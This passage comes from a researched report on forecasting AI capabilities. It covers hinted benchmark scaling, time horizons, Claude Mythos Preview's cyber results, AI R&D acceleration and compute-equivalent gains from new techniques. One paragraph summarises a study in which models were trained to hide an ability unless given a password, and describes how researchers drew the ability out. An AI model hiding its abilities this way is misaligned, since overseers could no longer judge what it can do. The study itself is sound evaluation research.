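For truncation and masking, the solutions must not give away the answer. GSM8K comes with worked solutions, and the team removed the answers from them. For AIME and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions from many fields, the team had frontier models write ten correct solutions per problem, then rewrite each one to stop before the final step. In a check, only 6 of the 2,360 rewritten solutions still stated the answer.

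Logits are the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. Logit mixing adds H times the teacher's logit to the weak model's logit for each token. Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, and the weak model gives the right one a logit of 1 and the wrong one 3, while the teacher gives them 4 and 0. The right token then has a probability of 12% at H = 0, 50% at H = 0.5 and 88% at H = 1. The teacher has to use the same set of tokens as the weak model, and its prompt can include the solution.

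All three kinds of hint raised accuracy smoothly, even for models that scored near zero without one. Masking helped steadily as H increased, while truncation did little until the model could see most of the solution. More help also had a similar effect to a larger model, so the team described both with one formula:

accuracy = max(F, b + (A − b) × S), where S = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)))

C is the logarithm of training compute or of the number of parameters. S is the usual S-shaped curve, scaled to run from b to the ceiling A. F is a floor that keeps the forecast flat until the curve rises above it. The constants β₁ and β₂ give the effects of scale and hints, and β₃ shifts the whole curve.

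A made-up example shows why this helps. Let β₁ be 2 and β₂ be 8, with accuracy running from 0 to 100%:

| Training compute | No hint | H = 0.25 | H = 0.5 | H = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 0.1% | 0.7% | 5% | 27% |
| 10^21 FLOP | 0.7% | 5% | 27% | 73% |
| 10^22 FLOP | 5% | 27% | 73% | 95% |
| 10^23 FLOP | 27% | 73% | 95% | 99% |

A developer who has trained only the two smaller models can't learn much from scores of 0.1% and 0.7%, which a short test might record as zero. But the rise from 27% to 73% in the last column shows how much a tenfold increase in compute helps, and the rise along the top row shows how much hints help. From these, the developer can calculate that the largest model would score 27% without a hint. The calculation relies on a constant trade-off between hints and scale, and here raising H by 0.25 always helps as much as a tenfold increase in compute.

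This was roughly true for real models. When the team fitted the formula to all the models in a family, its average error was 3.1 points for masking, 3.3 for truncation and 1.7 for logit mixing. Fitting a separate curve for every model and hint level gave errors of 1.6 to 1.8 points, but required many more constants.

Better models must also be able to make more use of a hint. As a control, the researchers replaced the model's answer with the right one in a share H of cases. Every model that scored zero by itself then had the same score at each value of H, so the scores couldn't be used to tell which model was closer to success. Treating additional attempts as hints improved on the standard curve, but less than masking and truncation did.

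### How accurate the hinted forecasts were

The longest test used Delphi, a series of open models built for research on scaling. The models' training compute ranges from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP, and the largest has 25 billion parameters. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the developers had predicted the largest model's final loss to within 0.2% from runs with 300 times less compute.

The largest Delphi model's score on GSM8K was much harder to forecast. It solved 25.9% of the problems, while every Delphi model below 10^22 FLOP solved between 0.5% and 2%. Van Adrichem and colleagues forecast the largest model's score to within 3 percentage points using logit mixing and models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP. A standard curve fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10^22 FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points.

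The two-step method, which forecasts the loss first, still predicted near-zero accuracy because the curve from loss to accuracy was again fitted only to near-zero scores. Results from other developers' stronger models can fill in the missing part of that curve, but small errors in the forecast loss then caused large errors in the predicted accuracy. A developer training the most capable model in the world would have no stronger models to use.

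This thousandfold extrapolation is far larger than any achieved with sampling or fine-tuning. However, it comes from one series of models and one benchmark, and it depended on repeated training runs. The team averaged scores from three seeds at every compute budget except the largest. Across nine forecasts from different sets of small models, the mean error was 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 when each budget had a single seed. Models trained with different seeds can learn different skills, so one unusual small run can skew the whole curve.

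Masking and truncation need no teacher, so the team could test them more widely, on Qwen and Gemma models as well as Delphi. The average of the two methods' forecasts was more accurate than the standard curve in 17 of 19 tests. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the averaged forecast missed by 3 points, compared with 88 for the standard curve. Across all families and benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

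Those 19 tests come from families in which some models scored zero and others did not, where a standard curve is most likely to fail. On Delphi, masking and truncation each missed by a lot beyond a tenfold increase in compute, one too low and the other too high. Averaging them worked well partly because the errors happened to cancel. Only Delphi was designed as a scaling experiment, so in the other families it is hard to tell a fault in the method from a difference in how the developers trained each model.

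Logit mixing can distort comparisons between models. A weak model often assigns similar probabilities to competing tokens, so the same H gives the teacher more influence over its output than over a better model's. As a result, some smaller Qwen2.5 models outscored larger ones at intermediate levels. Rescaling the teacher's logits reduced the forecast error from 6.4 to 4.8 points, but the researchers chose that correction after seeing the problem.

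Hinted tests use much less compute than a large training run but still require a lot of sampling. On AIME, masking and truncation together required about 12,600 answers from each model. Logit mixing on Delphi required roughly 240,000 short answers from each small model, with the teacher running alongside.

### What the forecaster must already have

Hints can also help with tasks that involve many actions. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) studied models that had only been pretrained and could not yet operate the tools needed to repair software. They took a successful repair by a fully trained model and reran the software's tests after each change to find the step that fixed the problem. They then gave each pretrained model everything up to that step and let it try 16 continuations.

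The results ranked ten models in almost the same order as their fully trained versions ranked on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The correlation was 0.988, which is what two adjacent models trading places would produce. The ranking helps a developer choose which model to train further, but it doesn't predict how well a larger model would perform.

Every method here starts from a known task. Sampling needs an automatic way to recognise success, and fine-tuning needs training examples. Truncation and masking need worked solutions to use as hints, so they can't be applied to a problem that no person or model has solved. Van Adrichem's team expects it to become harder to build benchmarks that have verified solutions but that the best models can't yet solve.

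Forecasting from a network's internals also requires knowing in advance what to look for. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when small models would learn to copy repeated text, but only because researchers already knew which attention head forms first. A developer worried about a particular dangerous skill can write a test for it and apply these methods while its models still fail, but the methods can't forecast a skill that nobody has thought to test for.

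## How have forecasts about the most advanced models fared?

Most tests of forecasting methods use models that already exist. OpenAI made two forecasts for GPT-4 before it had the results, and published them in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

### GPT-4

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss by fitting the formula L(C) = a × C^b + c to smaller models, where C is training compute, b is negative and c is the loss that extra compute cannot remove. Those models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The team made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run. The curve accurately predicted the final loss, measured on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data.

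OpenAI's other forecast was of the average logarithm of GPT-4's pass rate on the programming problems in HumanEval. OpenAI based it on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It used the formula that Krajewski's team later fitted to whole benchmarks, with this average in place of the logarithm of accuracy.

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for most of the others. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

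OpenAI chose favourable problems for its impressive thousandfold extrapolation. The formula only works for pass rates above zero, so the team used only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in many attempts. A new ability would be more likely to show up on the problems they excluded. The average logarithm of the pass rates also differs from the score a user would see. For example, a model that solves each of two problems half the time has the same average logarithm as one that solves the first a quarter of the time and the second every time, but their average pass rates are 50% and 62.5%. Outsiders can't repeat the exercise because OpenAI kept GPT-4's size, training compute and data secret.

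OpenAI also gave an example of a capability that was hard to predict. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. One of its tasks, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds and the outcome. The right answer depends only on the odds, but larger models had been more likely to judge by the outcome. GPT-4 reversed this trend, so extrapolating from earlier models would have wrongly predicted a decline in performance.

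### Time horizons

A percentage score stops showing progress once the best models get nearly everything right, and it doesn't tell a reader how big a job a model can do. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, instead estimates a time horizon:

1. Measure or estimate how long human experts need for each task in a collection.
2. Let the model attempt every task, usually several times.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time.
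4. Find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter standard.

A 50% horizon of three hours means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take people three hours. The model itself might finish those tasks in minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recommends using the 80% horizon to decide how much work to give a model without review, and notes that it is always much shorter than the 50% horizon. If the odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles, a model with a 50% horizon of three hours has an 80% horizon of 45 minutes.

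In March 2025, METR first estimated that the 50% horizon was doubling about every seven months. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR warned that recent data might predict the future better than the long trend. On tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the doubling time was already under three months.

The warning was justified. According to Understanding AI, a newsletter, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, could do 40-minute tasks in December 2024. If that length had doubled every seven months, it would have reached about an hour and a half by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, could do three-hour tasks. This compares only two models, but fits over longer periods also show faster growth. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months. In one of its scenarios, growth would slow to the old rate by the end of 2026. In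 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found little sign of such a slowdown in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, though they also found that progress was getting harder to measure.

### Cybersecurity tasks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates time horizons for cybersecurity tasks in self-contained test systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes at an 80% success rate, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

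In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. It then tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both models were well above the two trends.

| Estimate | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | Software | 7 months | 3.3 times |
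| AISI, November 2025 | Cybersecurity | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| AISI's fit to METR's data, 2026 | Software | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

AISI stressed that its curve was neither a prediction nor a fixed law. But anyone who planned with the November estimate would have expected less than half the yearly growth that the February estimate implied, and even the February estimate soon proved too low.

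It is very uncertain how far the two new models exceeded the trend. Only six tasks in the collection take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth as well after AISI removed the token limit. To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops below 80%, AISI needs tasks that the model often fails, and it had almost none left.

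A perfect record on six tasks also doesn't show that a model can do all tasks of that length. A model that could do 80% of them would still have a 26% chance of completing six picked at random.

AISI deliberately lowers the success rates with a token limit because, without it, the models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The limit keeps different models comparable but understates what they can do, especially the newer ones, which benefit most from a larger budget. The human times are also rough, since AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The trend before Mythos Preview is more robust, since the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

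### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not make it generally available, largely because of its cybersecurity capabilities. Instead, it gave selected partners access so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview presents these skills as part of a broad improvement that also covered software engineering, reasoning and computer use. After pretraining, the model went through what Anthropic calls substantial post-training and fine-tuning. The company attributes the gains it could identify to specific advances by human researchers but keeps the details confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement in cybersecurity came from a larger model, better data or new training methods.

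Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with earlier progress using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines hundreds of benchmarks into one number. The index measures model ability and benchmark difficulty on the same scale, and a model's expected score depends on the gap between them. In the simplest version, a gap of 0 gives a score of 50%, 1 gives 73%, 3 gives 95% and 4 gives 98%. One extra unit of ability therefore adds 23 points on a benchmark at the model's level but only 3 on a benchmark three units easier. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its index score uncertain.

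Anthropic then fitted one straight line to its models' scores up to a chosen date and another to the scores after it. The second line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as the first, depending on which of three dates the company chose. The second line is based on very few models, and Anthropic said it didn't know whether the faster pace would last.

Sceptics argued that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities, partly because GPT-5.5 matched it on several cybersecurity benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure whether a model can exploit a known weakness, into an index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

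Epoch AI also found that the two sides had partly been discussing different versions of Mythos Preview. Some tests used an early version that was close to GPT-5.5, while the version that partners received in April was much stronger. Many of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, so they couldn't show a gap between two very good models.

The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding unknown weaknesses is less convincing. At 21 organisations, the number of serious weaknesses on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same weaknesses with the same funding. In the heavily checked software curl, Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms. The sceptics may therefore have been right to doubt a large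 jump in finding weaknesses, although they were wrong about exploiting them.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

The system card also addressed whether AI had begun to speed up AI research. Anthropic's threshold was AI compressing two years of progress into one. In April it concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross that threshold, though it was less confident than for any earlier model. Staff reported being about four times as productive with the model as without AI. But research also needs compute for experiments, and Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

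By November, METR had spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's index, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

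METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the best internal model now said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. That is far short of the roughly fortyfold gain that Anthropic's April estimate seemed to require. Either the estimate was too pessimistic, the self-reports are unreliable, or other causes contributed more to the acceleration than METR thinks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR itself considered the self-reports very weak evidence.

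The figure of two is also uncertain. In Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and fall to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't judge it for themselves.

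According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. But he estimates that *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, was too cautious by only several months.

Such forecasts are hard to score unless the forecaster defines acceleration beforehand. For *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR asked for the probability that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. METR's 2026 figure can't settle that question because it is based on an index of benchmark scores, which doesn't measure effective compute.

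### The Riemann hypothesis

Forecasts about mathematics were off by years. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day.

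One week earlier, forecasters had still expected a solution in 2035, according to a comment by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The comment doesn't identify the forecasters or specify whether 2035 was a median. If it was, a forecaster who thought a proof equally likely in every year would have given it a chance of about 8% per year. When an event with an 8% chance happens, that is evidence against the forecast but doesn't prove it was bad. Mathematicians seem to have been more cautious still, expecting the problem to stand for decades, as the Czech broadcaster ČT24 reported in *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy od AI je správný* (2026).

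The Riemann hypothesis is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. Over more than fifty years, mathematicians had raised the share proven to lie there to 41.6%. In August, Claude raised it to 67.2% within weeks, as ČT24 reported in *AI zkusila vyřešit Riemannovu hypotézu* (2026). Its first attempt tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When asked to try again, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half, and two of them found the decisive ideas. The result was a warning of unusual ability, but it couldn't be used to predict when a full proof would come, since a method that reaches 67% may be unable to reach 100%.

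A forecaster can also be right about what a problem requires and still misjudge how soon someone will solve it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* recounts that in March, the mathematician Terence Tao said a proof would probably take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Alpöge describes combining two quite different ideas, which fits Tao's expectation. The mistake was to assume that people or machines would need many more years to find such a connection.

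### Broad measures and single abilities

Expressing these forecast errors as time makes them roughly comparable. If an index grows at 1.9 times its old rate for a year, it ends up about 11 months ahead of the old trend.

| Measure | Lead over the forecast or trend |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on its own index, after one year | 11 months (6 to 22) |
| Models from all developers on that index, after one year | 5 months |
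| Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | 7 months (3 to 13) |
| GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | 3 months (1 to 5) |
| The Riemann hypothesis | At least 8 years |

Forecasts of the broad measures were more accurate, partly because averages are easier to forecast. But the comparison exaggerates their advantage, since the Riemann hypothesis is in the table only because its proof was a famous surprise. A fair test would use a list of single abilities drawn up beforehand, including those that arrived on time or late.

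An error of 11 months in a one-year forecast is also large. OpenAI's loss forecast for GPT-4 was far more accurate, but OpenAI had an easier task because it knew how much compute the model would receive and how it would train it. Anyone extending a trend over time also has to guess what developers will build. Even a perfect forecast of a broad index would not have shown that a model's cybersecurity skills would be Anthropic's main reason to withhold it.

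### Size, training and faster research

On Hindsight Neglect, scores fell as models grew and then recovered in the largest one, GPT-4. But GPT-4 also differed from the older models in its data and further training, so the comparison doesn't show whether size caused the recovery. The faster doubling of time horizons also coincides with a change in training, since AISI starts that trend with the first reasoning models. A curve fitted to earlier models could not be used to predict what reasoning training would add.

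Even a single model's results can change from one version to the next. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two simulated networks that test long sequences of actions. The first version of Mythos Preview completed one network in 3 of 10 attempts and the other in none. A later checkpoint completed the first in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. Some of the difference could be luck, because a model that succeeds 15% of the time will fail ten attempts in a row about one time in five. But AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimate of what the best models can do.

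Faster research causes a different kind of error. A law relating compute to scores could stay accurate for a given training recipe while every forecast with a calendar date came out too late. METR's 2026 findings at Anthropic seem closest to this case, since METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. It also thought that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. That is compatible with Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, in which human researchers made the important advances and AI contributed later.

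## How much can a new technique add without a larger model?

METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that better techniques rather than more compute drove the acceleration there. An unlock is a technique that improves what a model can do at a given size. Some unlocks teach the model something new, while others only elicit what it learned earlier, as practice with multiple-choice questions seems to do for MMLU.

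Elicited abilities, which are already in the model, are harder to anticipate than taught ones. They can appear at any time after release, with little extra data or training, once someone finds the right method. Teaching an ability takes more of both, so a taught ability is less likely to appear without warning.

### Drawing out an ability or teaching one

Accuracy alone can't separate the two cases. A model that has an ability but doesn't show it gets the same score as one that lacks it, and fine-tuning can raise both to the same level. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much useful information the model absorbs on the way. They call this the excess description length (EDL):

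EDL = total loss on n training examples at first sight − n × final loss on new examples

"At first sight" means that the researchers record the loss on each example before the model trains on it. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. Here is a made-up case with 1,000 yes/no questions, where guessing costs one bit per question:

| | Total loss at first sight | 1,000 × final loss | EDL |
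|---|---|---|---|
| The model guesses on 10 questions, then its loss drops to 0.1 | 109 bits | 100 bits | 9 bits |
| The loss falls steadily from 1 to 0.1 over all 1,000 questions | 550 bits | 100 bits | 450 bits |
| The answers are random, so there is nothing to learn | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 0 bits |

The first two models start and finish with the same loss, but the second absorbs fifty times as much information. The first probably already had the ability and only lacked information about which task to do. In an example from Donoway and colleagues, the question "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably be answered with "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". One solved example can show which kind of answer is wanted.

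If a task has 100 separate, equally common parts and is taught with random examples, it takes about 519 examples on average for every part to come up. In this simple model, each new example adds more useful information as coverage nears completion, and less after that.

Fine-tuning also teaches the format of the answers. This produces a burst of early learning unrelated to the ability, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. EDL also depends on the training procedure, so comparisons are fair only if the procedure stays the same.

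*Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to real models on arithmetic, reading, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Eliciting a capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and a single example sometimes unlocked much of a model's best performance. In controlled experiments, this pattern depended on whether the model already had relevant knowledge. Such experiments are better evidence than a correlation across existing models.

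*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway et al., 2025) limits how many parameters fine-tuning may change. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. The pattern held across model families and sizes, and for reasoning models.

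A hundred parameters at 16 bits each hold 200 bytes, roughly two sentences of text. That is far too little to describe how to solve a range of hard problems, so most of the ability must already have been in the model. But "up to half" describes the best cases, and some of the gap may have been due to format. The result also doesn't rule out that other tasks require teaching the model new abilities.

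Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared ways of eliciting a model's abilities in *The Elicitation Game*. They trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. According to a summary of the paper, fine-tuning worked best, solved examples in the prompt worked fairly well, and directly altering the model's internal activity was ineffective. So if a model fails at a task when simply asked to do it, that is only weak evidence that it can't. But abilities that researchers hid on purpose may be easier or harder to recover than ones nobody has thought to use.

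The two kinds of unlock can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, and further training raises its success rate to nine in ten. In one sense the model already had the ability, but it succeeded too rarely for any user to have said so.

### Measuring a technique in training compute

A developer deciding what to work on, or a forecaster looking back, may care less about where a gain came from than how big it was. Ten extra points on a maths test and ten on a reading test aren't comparable, so Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert both into training compute:

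1. Measure the score of a model with training compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure its score with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need for that higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C to get the compute-equivalent gain (CEG).

The estimate for written reasoning uses Google's PaLM models. On GSM8K, prompting the 62-billion-parameter model to reason step by step raised its score by more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter model did. Both models were trained on 780 billion tokens, so the larger one used about 9 times as much training compute (540/62), which gives a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of about 9.

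That estimate is probably too high. The larger model was trained on only 1.4 tokens per parameter, far below the roughly 20 that is optimal under the corrected Hoffmann law. With more text it would have done better, and the technique's gain would have seemed smaller by comparison. When Davidson's team repeated the estimate with newer models, the gains were smaller.

Most of the surveyed techniques had a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 5 on at least one benchmark, meaning they improved performance as much as using more than five times the training compute would. Many had a CEG above 20. The one-time cost of any extra training was usually below 1% of the cost of pretraining.

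| Technique | CEG | Extra training, as a share of pretraining | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, about 2 on others | None | 5 to 50 times as much |
| Written reasoning | About 9 on several benchmarks | None | Up to 10 times |
| Toolformer (calculator, search and other tools) | Over 20 on facts and maths, none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
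| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on maths | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Minerva (fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text) | About 5 on science, over 67 on hard maths | 10% | Unchanged |
| InstructGPT | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many benchmarks | 0.3% | Unchanged |

A very high CEG can mean that the technique is good or that extra compute barely helps with the task. Suppose a technique adds 10 points. If a tenfold increase in compute also adds 10 points, the CEG is 10. If a tenfold increase adds only 2 points, the CEG is 100,000 for the same improvement. One of Davidson's rough fits gave Minerva with majority voting a CEG of 1.2 million on hard maths, though the team found some of these figures implausible. CEG is meaningless for tasks that no plain language model can do at any size, such as browsing the web.

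The team ran no experiments of its own and relied on a single published paper for most techniques, whose authors had a strong incentive to choose benchmarks that made their technique look good. The team also suspects that gains overlap, so two techniques that each match a 10-fold increase in compute would together match less than a 100-fold increase. The survey is still useful as a rough guide. It suggests that additions after pretraining that need little compute could improve performance on particular tasks as much as using 10 to 100 times more compute would.

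### From written reasoning to reasoning models

Reasoning models began as a prompting trick. A model that has to answer immediately can do only a fixed amount of computation before its first token. If it writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, it can use each one as input for the next. Researchers first had models write their working on a "scratchpad", and in 2022 a team that included Jason Wei put a few worked solutions in the prompt for the model to imitate. Another group then fine-tuned a model on chains of thought it had written itself, and its maths scores rose further.

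The next step was to use RL to reward chains of thought that led to the right answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the first publicly released model trained this way. During training, o1 learned to recognize its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when one wasn't working. Its accuracy rose smoothly with more RL and with more time on each question.

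| Correct on one attempt, as reported by OpenAI | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| MATH | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (a set of hard GPQA questions) | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

The gain on competition maths was very large, but the gain on MMLU, where GPT-4o already did well, was slight. The scores collected in Epoch AI's *o1-preview* also show a large gain in maths. The model scored 31% against GPT-4o's 6% on a mock AIME, and 82% against 51% on the hardest MATH problems. But in the same collection it scored only 50% on GPQA Diamond, one point above GPT-4o and far below OpenAI's figure. Differences in how the two organisations ran the test may explain this, but the size of the gain is less certain in science than in maths.

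OpenAI had evidence that the method was promising more than a year before it released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), recalls that in mid-2023 a research project called RLSlow produced the first results that gave the team confidence it could scale up the training of reasoning models. Until the release, anyone forecasting from public scores lacked the most important evidence about where scores were heading. Outsiders had read the papers on written reasoning and on training models to check solutions, but they had no proof that RL on chains of thought would keep improving results with more compute. Pachocki is writing three years later and gives no scores, so it's hard to say how strong the early results were.

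In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open reasoning model, along with a description of its training. *The State Of LLMs 2025* (Raschka, 2025) reports that turning DeepSeek's V3 model into R1 cost an estimated $294,000, compared with about $5 million for V3's final training run. Both figures leave out salaries and failed experiments.

In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) from reasoning training. The researchers fitted a sigmoid relating ordinary models' scores to their pretraining compute, then used it to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model's score. For o1 compared with GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, the gain was about 9 times. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models, estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central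 value of about 10. Reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the compute.

Part of that gain comes from thinking for longer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI could separate the effect of longer thinking from that of reasoning training, and it found that the two contributed about equally. If the total gain is tenfold, each is worth a factor of roughly 3. This split relies on a guess that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the previous model plus reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed. Reasoning brought essentially no gain on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, and it barely helped with guessing where a photograph was taken or writing fiction.

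### Why forecasts miss new techniques

Hoffmann's law does not account for techniques that nobody has invented yet. Forecasts of benchmark scores over time reflect the effect of past techniques, but they combine gains from new techniques with gains from larger models, and the two need not continue at the same rate.

Suppose developers quadruple training compute every year, and better techniques raise scores as much as another tripling of compute would. Scores then rise as if compute had grown twelvefold each year. A forecaster who attributes the whole rise to size will expect too much from a larger model with unchanged techniques. If a new technique then has the same effect as ten times more compute, scores will jump about 11 months ahead of the trend, because that is how long tenfold growth takes at a rate of twelvefold a year.

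A new technique may have sped up progress in 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models gained about 8 points a year on its capabilities index before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, but the first came five months before o1-preview, so reasoning can't easily account for all of the speedup.

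Forecasts based on training compute can even rank models in the wrong order. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had focused on further training of a smaller model, according to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A forecaster who went by total training compute would have expected GPT-5 to be the weaker model.

### Many small techniques or a few large ones

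The difficulty of predicting individual techniques wouldn't matter much if new ones arrived often enough. Forecasters might then predict their combined effect, as an insurer can predict a year's claims quite well without knowing which houses will burn down. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) offers some support for this. It collects three estimates of how long the compute needed for a given level of performance takes to halve: 8, 7.5 and 6 months. These correspond to yearly efficiency gains of 2.8, 3 and 4 times, which is close agreement for something so hard to measure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that the underlying exponential had gone about as he expected over three years, give or take a year or two.

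But a margin of a year or two is wide enough that the claim would hold whether or not a new technique added as much as reasoning training did.

Other estimates agree less well. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of a 10-fold gain per year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher figure for how fast the compute needed to match an existing level of performance is falling. Reasoning training was worth about two ordinary years of progress if the yearly gain is 3-fold, but only about one if it is 10-fold, which would support the steady view.

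Epoch AI also doubts that the steady trend comes from many small ideas. Much of it may come from better training data, or from a few big changes whose benefit grows with scale. In one set of experiments, replacing an LSTM (an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time) with a modern transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A developer who kept scaling up transformers would therefore have measured new efficiency gains every year without inventing anything. In that case, the trend depends on growing compute and would slow if compute grew more slowly. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated to 10^23.

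Pachocki holds a similar view. He thinks people discover new algorithms largely in the course of scaling, because finding and testing them takes a lot of compute. He also says OpenAI's large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company.

Neither side's numbers are strong enough to settle the matter, and even a perfectly steady average would help only with broad measures.

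### Long context and hard reasoning as candidates

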